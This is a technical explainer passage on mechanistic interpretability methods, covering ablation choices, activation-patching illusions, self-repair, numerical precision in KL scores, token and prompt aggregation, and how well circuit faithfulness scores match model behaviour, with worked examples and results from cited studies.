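For the median component, zero ablation gives a score about nine times as high as optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times as high and mean ablation three times as high. Matched prompts give nearly the same median score as optimal ablation, but their average score is more than eight times as high. A minority of components must therefore have much larger effects when the names change, possibly because the replacement inserts the wrong names.

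Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over optimal ablation to spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than a zero does. This follows from their definition of spoofing, which is debatable for zero ablation. If later components depend on a head's average output, zeroing the head removes something the model uses. Someone asking whether the model can do without the head would count that as a loss, but optimal ablation can supply the missing constant.

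The optimal constant also depends on the metric. A constant trained to preserve the whole output distribution may not be the best for preserving a logit difference.

In circuit searches, Li and Janson found that optimal ablation made small circuits look much more faithful. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections intact, the best circuit for the indirect-object task had a KL 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They also compared circuits found by algorithms with the one found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had a KL 84–85% lower. Li and Janson consider this evidence for optimal ablation, but their argument depends on the hand-found circuit being close to the best possible.

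To check a high score for spoofing, researchers can replace the component's output with a trained constant and measure the effect again. If the score drops a lot, most of it came from the original replacement rather than from losing information about the prompt.

### Corrupting the input and choosing a direction

To create the corrupted run for a patching experiment, researchers can add noise to some of the input vectors or replace the tokens. Noise works on any prompt, but it leaves traces of the original tokens and gives the model inputs unlike those in its training data. Replacing tokens keeps the input natural but requires a second prompt of the same form.

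The type of corruption affects which parts of the network appear important. In Zhang and Nanda's test of factual recall, for example, the effects looked more concentrated at the last subject token when tokens were replaced than when noise was added.

On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson compared noise with a third option, which replaces the subject's token vectors with a trained constant. The correct answer's average probability fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the trained constant. They then restored the clean outputs of attention layers at the last token, in windows of five neighbouring layers. With noise, the most any window recovered was 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows centred around layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the trained constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the windows around layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7%.

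Li and Janson call this a more precise localisation. It is more concentrated, but that doesn't show it is more accurate. Their score also uses probability, which can exaggerate the gap between strong and weak effects. Repeating the experiment with a different corruption and a score based on logits would help check the result. If a layer stands out every time, its rank is less likely to be due to the corruption.

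Researchers can test whether a whole circuit reproduces the full model's answer either by running the corrupted prompt and restoring clean outputs inside the circuit, or by running the clean prompt and corrupting everything outside it. The choice matters because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a restored head sends its clean output to every later component, including those outside the circuit. Clean information can then reach the answer by routes the circuit doesn't include. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit closes those routes. A circuit that passes only the restoration test may therefore depend on the rest of the model.

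### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in an ablation experiment:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to alter a unit's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge) or an entire path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove the signal from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
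- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. To see whether this matters, they retested Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained their published recovery of 87% by replacing heads outside the circuit with averages, taking account of token positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the recovered logit difference |
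|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the most direct test of their claim is to ablate all the other connections at those positions. Ablating whole heads is more lenient, because it leaves intact every connection between the circuit's heads, including ones outside the circuit. Yet the stricter test produced a logit difference larger than the full model's, which is also a failure of faithfulness.

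The last row of the table involves no change to the model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The ratio of the averages is 3/3.5, or 86%. The ratios for the two prompts are 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Averaging the ratios gives the prompt with the small original difference as much weight as the other, so a tiny denominator can distort the result.

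Recovery also varied greatly between prompts. It exceeded 10,000% on some, and the interquartile range reached 50%. Recovery was consistently higher when the correct name came second in the sentence than when it came first. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. For the Python documentation task, ablating connections with averages gave a much better result than with resampling, and the choice of token positions also had a large effect. The sports circuit scored lower with resampling than with averages, though Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls facts rather than to find a complete circuit.

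The next experiments used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program calculates the share of "x" tokens so far, and one connection in its transformer carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the connection destroys this information but resampling leaves it unchanged, so the circuit needs the connection only when the test uses zeroing.

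*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* judged its searches on these models against circuits defined by zero ablation, even though the searches used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling instead and made all three search methods work on connections, all three recovered those circuits perfectly. The earlier errors had come from a mismatch between the test and the search.

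Researchers can prevent this mismatch by choosing an ablation that matches their claim. For example, if they describe a circuit as connections at certain positions, they should ablate connections and distinguish those positions. Reporting results for several replacement values, and the spread over prompts, shows whether a good average depends on one set-up.

### When later components compensate

An important head can score low because later components make up for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. For example, when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, backup heads stood in for them.

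*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect by comparing the change in the output with the change in the ablated head's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If ablation removes a direct contribution of 2 logits but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.5, later components have supplied the other 1.5. The paper applied resample ablation to individual heads in Pythia-1B over 1 million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still caused a small, noticeable change in the logits.

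Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally lower the correct answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated the three name movers of GPT-2 small and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair. When no earlier heads promote the correct name, these two have less to suppress, so they lower its logit by less. Other heads compensate differently, by acting as backups.

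Optimal ablation doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Training selects the constant that does the least damage, which may be one that activates the backups. A low score could then mean either that the model never needed the head or that it has a good substitute.

Comparing a head's score with its direct contribution can reveal whether other components compensate when it is ablated. If the contribution is large but the score is small, researchers can ablate the head again while holding later components at their original outputs, or ablate it together with the suspected backups. The comparison doesn't work for heads that act mainly through other heads, because their direct contribution is small anyway. For those heads, only ablating groups of heads is likely to reveal the compensation.

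### When a patch activates an unused pathway

Patching can also produce the reverse error and give a high score to something the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

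$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is zero on every input, so only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates. The runs differ by 4 in the first coordinate and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The patch looks completely successful, although neither of the coordinates it changed carries the input to the output in normal use.

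This illusion can easily arise in the hidden activations of a transformer's MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, these activations have 3,072 dimensions, but the layer writes to a residual stream with only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. A direction can combine one of these dimensions that distinguishes the two prompts with a dimension outside this group that could change the answer but normally stays almost constant.

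Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to control whether the model acts as if the correct name came first or second in the sentence. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer in the task. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the name movers read this information. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value, and the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

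| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Flipped predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

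Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference to counting flipped predictions, because a component that removes about half of the difference may flip almost no answers on its own. Here, a researcher using the flip rate would have dismissed the misleading MLP direction, but also a real component with a moderate effect. A researcher cannot identify the illusion from a single patch with either metric.

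The pattern also appeared outside this task. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction in an MLP layer could make the model give the wrong location for a landmark, even though patching the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so the success of a trained direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

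Whether a direction counts as "unused" depends partly on how one describes the network. In the small example, rotating the coordinates would make the misleading direction look like the working one. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

Two further patches can reveal the illusion. The first replaces the component's whole activation. In the small network, replacing the first two coordinates completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The second patches only along the part of the direction that can affect later components. The MLP direction lost most of its effect in both tests, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it.

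## Computing the score: precision, token positions and prompts

Two researchers can ablate the same head in the same way and use the same metric but still get different scores, because the score also depends on how precisely they compute the metric, which response tokens they score and which prompts they use.

### Rounding errors in KL

Most components have little effect, so most scores compare two nearly identical output distributions. KL divergence is hard to compute accurately in this situation. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and an ablation changes these to 0.5005 and 0.4995. Forward KL is then

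$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5005} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4995} = -0.00049975 + 0.00050025 = 0.0000005$$

Each term is about 1,000 times as large as the total, and the two almost cancel. If the ablation had changed the probabilities by a tenth as much, the terms would be about a tenth as large, but the KL would be only a hundredth as large.

The same holds for changes inside the network. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the approximation

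$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top F\,\delta h$$

for a small change $\delta h$ in an activation, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output distribution is to changes in each direction. Halving the change therefore cuts the KL to a quarter.

The FP32 format keeps about seven significant digits and FP16 about three. BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but keeps fewer digits. In FP32, rounding can put each log-probability in the example off by up to $3\times10^{-8}$. An error of that size hardly affects a term of 0.0005, but the entire KL after the smaller change is only $5\times10^{-9}$, so the computed value could be far too high, zero or negative.

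Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured these errors in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. They ablated connections in GPT-2 models one at a time and scored each by the KL between the original and ablated outputs. They recomputed the KL from the same logits in FP64, which keeps about 16 digits. The table shows the share of scores that were negative or more than 10% off, and how many of the true top 1,000 connections the original scores recovered.

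| Task and model | Format | Wrong scores | Top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19.3% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 45.8% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium (13% of connections) | FP32 | 58.8% | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.1% | 37.5% |

In FP32, the errors affect only tiny scores. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, no score above $10^{-6}$ was wrong, but at least 97% of those below $10^{-8}$ were. The strongest connections therefore keep their ranking, but a search that removes connections below a very low threshold can wrongly keep or remove some. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, 84 of about 32,500 connections fell on the wrong side of it, compared with none at $10^{-4}$.

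The share of wrong scores doesn't reliably show how badly the ranking is affected. In BF16, only 2.5% of the scores were wrong, but about 15% of the top 1,000 connections were missing.

PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the usual advice is to clamp them to zero. This removes the visible sign of the error but leaves most wrong scores unchanged, because most are positive. In the FP16 test on the indirect-object task, about 26,000 scores were wrong but only three were negative. Clamping also biases an average upwards, because it removes errors that push a score below zero but keeps errors that make a score too high.

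The remedy is to compute the KL directly from the logits, using a formula in which no term is negative. If $w_i = \ln(p_i/q_i)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i q_i\left(w_i e^{w_i} - e^{w_i} + 1\right)$$

This equals the usual definition because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. When $w_i$ is small, each term is about $q_i w_i^2/2$, so no term is larger than the total. In the example, the two terms are 0.00000025 each. The code has to compute $w_i$ from differences between the original and altered logits, and evaluate the bracket in a way that stays accurate near zero. With this method, Yang and colleagues got no wrong scores in FP32.

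A simpler option is to convert the logits to FP64 before applying softmax and then use the ordinary KL function. Converting the probabilities afterwards is too late, because the program has already rounded them.

Neither method can undo rounding inside the model. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the median score was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ in FP16 and $8.8\times10^{-7}$ in FP32, so most of a typical FP16 score was rounding noise from the model. Even when KL was computed accurately, the FP16 and FP32 rankings had a correlation of only 0.63, and only 0.39 in GPT-2 medium. Computing KL more accurately also made little difference to a full ACDC search in half precision, where at most 3.3% more connections agreed with the FP32 circuit. Researchers who want to rank weak connections should therefore run the model in FP32 as well.

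Whole heads and MLP layers are usually easier to score than single connections. In Li and Janson's tests on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating a single head or MLP layer gave an average KL between 0.0035 and 0.058, depending on the replacement value. Even the lowest average is over 1,000 times the level at which FP32 errors appeared in the connection scores, so FP32 rounding is unlikely to change which components rank highest.

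By default, PyTorch's KL loss divides the total by the number of rows times the vocabulary size, which makes the score tens of thousands of times too small for a typical model. In FP16 the result can round to zero. For a lightly compressed language model, the reported value ranged from 0 to 58% of the correct one, depending on the number of rows processed at once. The "batchmean" setting divides only by the number of rows.

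### Which tokens to score

In the sentence about John and Mary, the next token is the answer. A refusal takes many tokens, and its first token may not distinguish it from compliance. Suppose a chat model starts its refusals with "I cannot" and its compliant responses with "I can". Altering a head leaves the first-token distribution unchanged, so the KL there is 0. At the second token, "cannot" falls from 0.95 to 0.30 and "can" rises from 0.05 to 0.70:

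$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.30} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} = 0.96 \text{ nats}$$

A researcher who scored only the first token would conclude that the head does nothing, although altering it lowers the chance of refusal by 65 percentage points.

Researchers can avoid this by scoring every token of a response. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, first let the original model answer a prompt $x$, giving the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$. They then feed this response to the altered model and average the KL over its tokens:

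$$D(x) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\Vert\,Q(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Both models receive the same text at every step, so a difference in their outputs at one token doesn't lead to different inputs at the next.

However, averaging over tokens can dilute a decisive change. If the response to the harmful request has 128 tokens and only the second distribution changes, the average KL is 0.0075 nats. The score also depends on the response's length, since the same change gives 0.19 nats over five tokens and 0.0038 over 256.

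The next table compares this head with another that slightly changes the wording throughout the response. The second head adds 0.02 nats at every token but doesn't make compliance more likely.

| Score over 128 tokens | Head that weakens refusal | Head that changes wording |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.0075 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.96 | 2.56 |
| Largest value at any token | 0.96 | 0.02 |

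Only ranking by the largest value puts the refusal head first. The largest value is useful alongside the average, but it can also come from a token where the model merely switched between two synonyms.

The sum has a clearer meaning than the average. If researchers sample responses from the original model, the expected sum equals the forward KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses, so it is the right value to use in Pinsker's inequality. Using the average of 0.0075 would wrongly limit the change in the chance of refusal to 6 percentage points, when it actually fell by 65.

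Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used their average to test heads they had selected by "synergy", meaning information available only from two heads together. They estimated synergy from how the size of each head's output varied over 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. They then ablated more and more heads, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the result with five runs that ablated heads in random order.

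The output of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models changed more when the synergistic heads were ablated first. The same was true in a DeepSeek model for experts, the alternative feed-forward networks that the model switches between. In a separate test, adding noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. This suggests that the larger KL reflected more than a change of wording.

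Synergy may not be the reason, however. The most synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers, while the random order drew from all layers, so the middle layers may just matter more. Comparing each head with random heads from the same layer would help separate the two explanations. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* makes this comparison.

The third option is to let the altered model write its own response. In the refusal example, about 70% of its sampled responses would start with "I can", up from 5% before the alteration. This option comes closest to what a user would see, and it includes the effect of an early change on the rest of the response. Scoring the altered model on an original response that starts with "I cannot" doesn't show what it would have written after "I can", which might be harmful instructions or another way of declining.

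When the original and altered models each write their own response, KL divergence no longer isolates the effect of the alteration once the responses differ, because the distributions at the same position then follow different texts. Researchers have to compare the responses themselves, for example by judging whether they are harmful.

The result also depends on how the model chooses tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, a fall in the probability of "cannot" from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the response unchanged, while a fall to 0.30 can change it completely if another token becomes more likely. Sampling several responses per prompt makes smaller changes visible, but it requires more computing and adds random variation.

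### Combining scores from many prompts

The mean over prompts gives the typical total effect, but a few prompts can dominate it. Suppose altering one head produces a KL of 0.02 nats on each of 100 prompts, and altering another produces 1 nat on one of those prompts and 0 on the rest. The first head has the higher mean (0.02 compared with 0.01) and median (0.02 compared with 0), but the second has a much higher maximum, which matters more if the one affected prompt is a harmful request that the model now answers.

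The maximum score tends to rise as researchers add prompts, so it is hard to compare between studies of different sizes. The 95th percentile is more stable but does not reflect large changes that occur on fewer than one prompt in 20. For rare failures, reporting the share of prompts that score above a fixed threshold and reading the responses to those prompts is more informative.

To estimate how much a score depends on the particular prompts, researchers can use the bootstrap:

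1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with the same total number and with repeats allowed.
2. Recompute the summary score on this set.
3. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the head that matters on one prompt in 100, the interval for the mean runs from 0 to about 0.03 nats. About 37% of the resampled sets don't contain the exceptional prompt. When comparing two heads, researchers should use the same resampled prompts for both and compute an interval for the difference, because prompts that give one head a high score often give the other a high score too.

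The bootstrap can't reveal effects that don't appear on the original prompts. If a head matters on 1% of possible prompts, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those prompts. Every score is then zero, and the bootstrap interval has zero width.

The prompts also have to leave room for the score to change. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got 0% of arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% right on a copying task, where an ablation could lower accuracy a lot, but accuracy would stay the same if the model became less confident without changing its answers.

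### Measuring the noise floor

Even an unaltered model can give slightly different outputs when run in different ways. Yang and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by processing the same text in batches of eight and then one piece at a time. The KL between the two runs was about $6\times10^{-11}$ nats in FP32, $1.8\times10^{-5}$ in FP16 and 0.0011 in BF16. With a different implementation of attention in BF16, the KL rose to 0.039, and the most likely token changed at 8% of positions.

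These values come from one model and one text, but they show why a small score needs a baseline. If GPT-2 small had a similar noise floor, a head with a KL of 0.001 would be easy to detect in FP32 but indistinguishable from noise in BF16. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't help, because KL is never negative, so the noise can't cancel out the way random positive and negative errors in a logit difference can.

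Researchers can measure the floor by rerunning the original model under the same conditions as the altered one. This run uses the same replacement code, but replaces the component's output with an identical copy. The KL should then be close to zero. A large value points to a programming error or a difference in how the two runs were set up.

### Variation between discovered circuits

Small changes in scores matter more when a search uses them to decide which connections belong to a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's score as a random variable that depends on the prompt and its corrupted version. They computed exact patching scores for individual indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, and the scores varied widely even though all the prompts tested the same behaviour.

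They also resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the whole circuit search each time, on three tasks and with models that included Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 1,000 connections each that share 800 score 0.67. The circuits changed substantially with the sample, and also with the wording of the prompts, the corruption and the choice between mean and median. Fast approximations to patching also added noise.

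Some of this instability may be harmless. Connections close to the cutoff can easily move in or out of the circuit, and the Jaccard index counts them as much as the strongest connections. An interval for each score would show whether a circuit's main connections are also uncertain.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better approximation can reduce the variation between samples. The existing method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in $K$ steps and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to a connection's activation. It gives every step the same weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each step by how far the activation actually moves:

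$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the sensitivity is 4 and the activation stays at 0. In the second, the sensitivity is 0 and the activation moves to 1. CEAP gives a score of 0 because the activation changes only when the output doesn't respond to it, while EAP-IG gives 2.

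Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits found with each set in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful.

Rewording the prompts can change the circuit that is found. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap between groups. The circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks also differed between templates.

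An average over all templates can therefore describe a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them. Similarly, adding prompts from a single template narrows the confidence interval without showing what happens with other templates. If the claim is about a task in general, researchers should use several templates and resample whole templates as well as the prompts within them.

Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They compared templates only in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so it's uncertain whether this holds for larger models. Training models with sparser connections didn't clearly solve the problem.

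They are less concerned about extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts, which they attribute mostly to small denominators rather than to faulty circuits.

### What to report

To reproduce a score, another researcher needs to know how the component was altered and every choice made in computing the score. The table gives an example for a KL score.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Alteration | One head's output before the projection matrix, replaced with its mean over 1,000 listed prompts |
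| Comparison | Forward KL in nats |
| Precision | Model in FP32, KL computed in FP64 from the logits |
| Token positions | Average and largest value over the first 128 response tokens, excluding the prompt |
| Response text | Written by the original model, always choosing the most likely token |
| Prompts | 500 prompts from ten templates, chosen before scoring the heads |
| Summary | Mean, median and share of prompts above 0.1 nats |
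| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 1,000 resamples of templates and prompts |
| Noise floor | KL between two runs of the unaltered model |
| Set-up | Model version, software version, hardware and batch size |

The same software can give different results on different hardware. In Yang and colleagues' tests of PyTorch's KL formulas, 27% of FP32 values differed between a CPU and a GPU, although the overall error rates were similar. Publishing the score for each prompt lets other researchers calculate a different average or interval without rerunning the model.

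## Testing whether a metric picks the right components

A score can be accurate and reproducible and still rank the wrong components highest. To check for this, researchers can compare the rankings from different metrics and then test each ranking against the behaviour they want to explain.

### Comparing rankings

The prompts and the alteration have to stay the same throughout, so that only the metric differs:

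1. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set.
2. Alter each component in turn on the selection prompts and compute every metric from the same outputs.
3. Rank the components by the size of their effect under each metric, and record the sign separately if there is one.
4. Measure how similar the rankings are.
5. Alter the top $k$ components of each ranking together on the test prompts and measure the change in behaviour. Repeat for several values of $k$.
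6. Do the same for many random sets of $k$ components from the same layers.

Step 3 ignores the sign because a head that hurts the correct answer would otherwise rank last by logit difference and near the top by KL, even though both metrics detect its effect.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks, and the $n$ components have no ties, it is

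$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the first $k$ components that two rankings have in common. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose two metrics rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small identically, except that the heads in places 1–10 swap with those in places 11–20, in order. The rank correlation is 0.996, yet the top tens have no heads in common. Two random top tens would have an average of 0.7 heads in common, so an overlap of one head is little evidence that two metrics agree.

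The behaviour in step 5 should not be measured with one of the metrics being compared. If researchers judge the rankings by KL, for example, the KL ranking has a built-in advantage. For the indirect-object task, they could count how often the model picks the right name. The random sets in step 6 show whether a ranking gives information beyond which layers matter.

Two rankings with little overlap can both pass this test if several components can perform the same function. Agreement between rankings doesn't show that either is right, because metrics computed from the same outputs all miss effects that don't appear in those outputs. For example, any metric computed only from the first token of a response will miss a head that affects only the second token.

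*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs six checks on a circuit and includes matched baselines. The library uses several checks instead of a single faithfulness score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Faithfulness scores for circuits of equal size

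Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. They used four language-model tasks with circuits from earlier research: the indirect-object, greater-than and acronym tasks on GPT-2 small, and the Python documentation task on a four-layer model. They also used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of transformers built to contain known mechanisms. They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit may preserve more behaviour simply because it keeps more of the model.

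They computed two numbers for each circuit $S$. The faithfulness score $F(S)$ is the negative of the average forward KL from the full model's output to the circuit's over 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. The behavioural score $Q(S)$ is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. For the greater-than task, $Q$ instead counts any later year as correct. To compute $F$, they replaced everything outside the circuit with resampled values, averages or zeros. For $Q$, they always used resampled values, with three replacement prompts for each test prompt.

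If $B$ is the circuit with better behaviour and $W$ the one with worse behaviour, the score misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of all pairs, or fewer if some are tied.

In the first experiment, which used no search algorithm, Geng and colleagues replaced some of each known circuit's components, from a single one up to 75%, with components from outside the circuit. They made up to 30 random versions at each level of replacement. They also repeated the scoring with two other metrics, logit difference and probability difference. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that each metric misranked.

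| Task | Replacement | KL | Logit difference | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Resampling | 6.1% | 2.9% | 9.8% |
| | Zero | 19.5% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| Greater-than | Resampling | 4.4% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| | Zero | 53.4% | 24.6% | 29.7% |
| Python documentation | Resampling | 5.6% | 6.3% | 52.9% |
| | Zero | 18.6% | 16.8% | 75.2% |
| Acronyms | Resampling | 7.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
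| | Zero | 33.8% | 20.2% | 31.7% |

No metric is best in every case. With zero replacement, KL is no better than guessing on the greater-than task. When it wrongly scored one circuit above another, that circuit gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average. Logit difference does much better there but very badly on the indirect-object task. This may be because both difference scores can be higher for a circuit that exaggerates the full model's preference.

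Using averages usually gave results between those for resampling and zeros. KL on the indirect-object task was an exception, misranking 24.7% of pairs with averages compared with 19.5% with zeros.

The second experiment used circuits from four search methods: ACDC, EAP-IG, the simpler gradient method EAP, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. Each method ran 30 times per task, on separate prompts. The next table shows how often KL misranked two circuits found by the same method on the four language-model tasks. The number in brackets is the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the better KL score in those pairs.

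| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the metric made little difference overall on these tasks. Under resampling, KL misranked 18.0% of all pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. But in the ten InterpBench models, logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs, compared with 8.7% for KL and 7.4% for probability difference.

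These results also show that metrics can agree on a wrong ranking. Across the three kinds of replacement, KL misranked discovered circuits in 4,618 comparisons on the language-model tasks, and both other metrics were also wrong in 1,354 of these (29%). Checking all three metrics would therefore have raised doubts about only the remaining 71% of KL's errors.

### How serious the misranking is

Many of the misranked pairs of circuits behaved almost identically. For discovered circuits under resampling, the median misranked pair differed in $Q$ by 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two answers out of 300, which another set of test prompts could easily reverse. Only 36 of the 5,316 pairs (0.7%) were misranked with a difference of at least 5 points, compared with 506 (9.5%) under zero replacement. EAP-IG's high misranking rate under resampling probably reflects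 such near-ties, because its circuits averaged a $Q$ of 98.1% on the indirect-object task and 99.7% on the greater-than task.

A misranked pair also doesn't always mean that KL is wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.80 and 0.20. The first changes the answer with a KL of 0.0008 nats, while the second keeps it with a KL of 0.21 nats. The second circuit scores higher on $Q$, although the first reproduces the model's uncertainty far better.

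Because $Q$ itself uses resampling, part of the increase in misranking under zero replacement may arise only because zeroing and resampling rank circuits differently. The zero-based scores might have done better if the behavioural test had also used zeros. The resampling results avoid this mismatch, so they are stronger evidence that faithfulness doesn't always match behaviour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$ also doesn't test whether a circuit uses the right mechanism, since a circuit can reach the same answers in a different way.

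The InterpBench models partly address this, because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, the known circuit matched 99.9% of the full model's answers on the test prompts. With zero replacement, KL ranked the edited circuit above the known one in 129 of 180 comparisons, even though those edited circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, KL ranked the edited circuit higher in only two comparisons, both with tiny differences in $Q$.

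### Restoring part of the original context

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive inputs from components outside it. Replacing those inputs changes what the circuit computes, and one circuit may be disrupted less by the replacements than another even if it reproduces the model less well.

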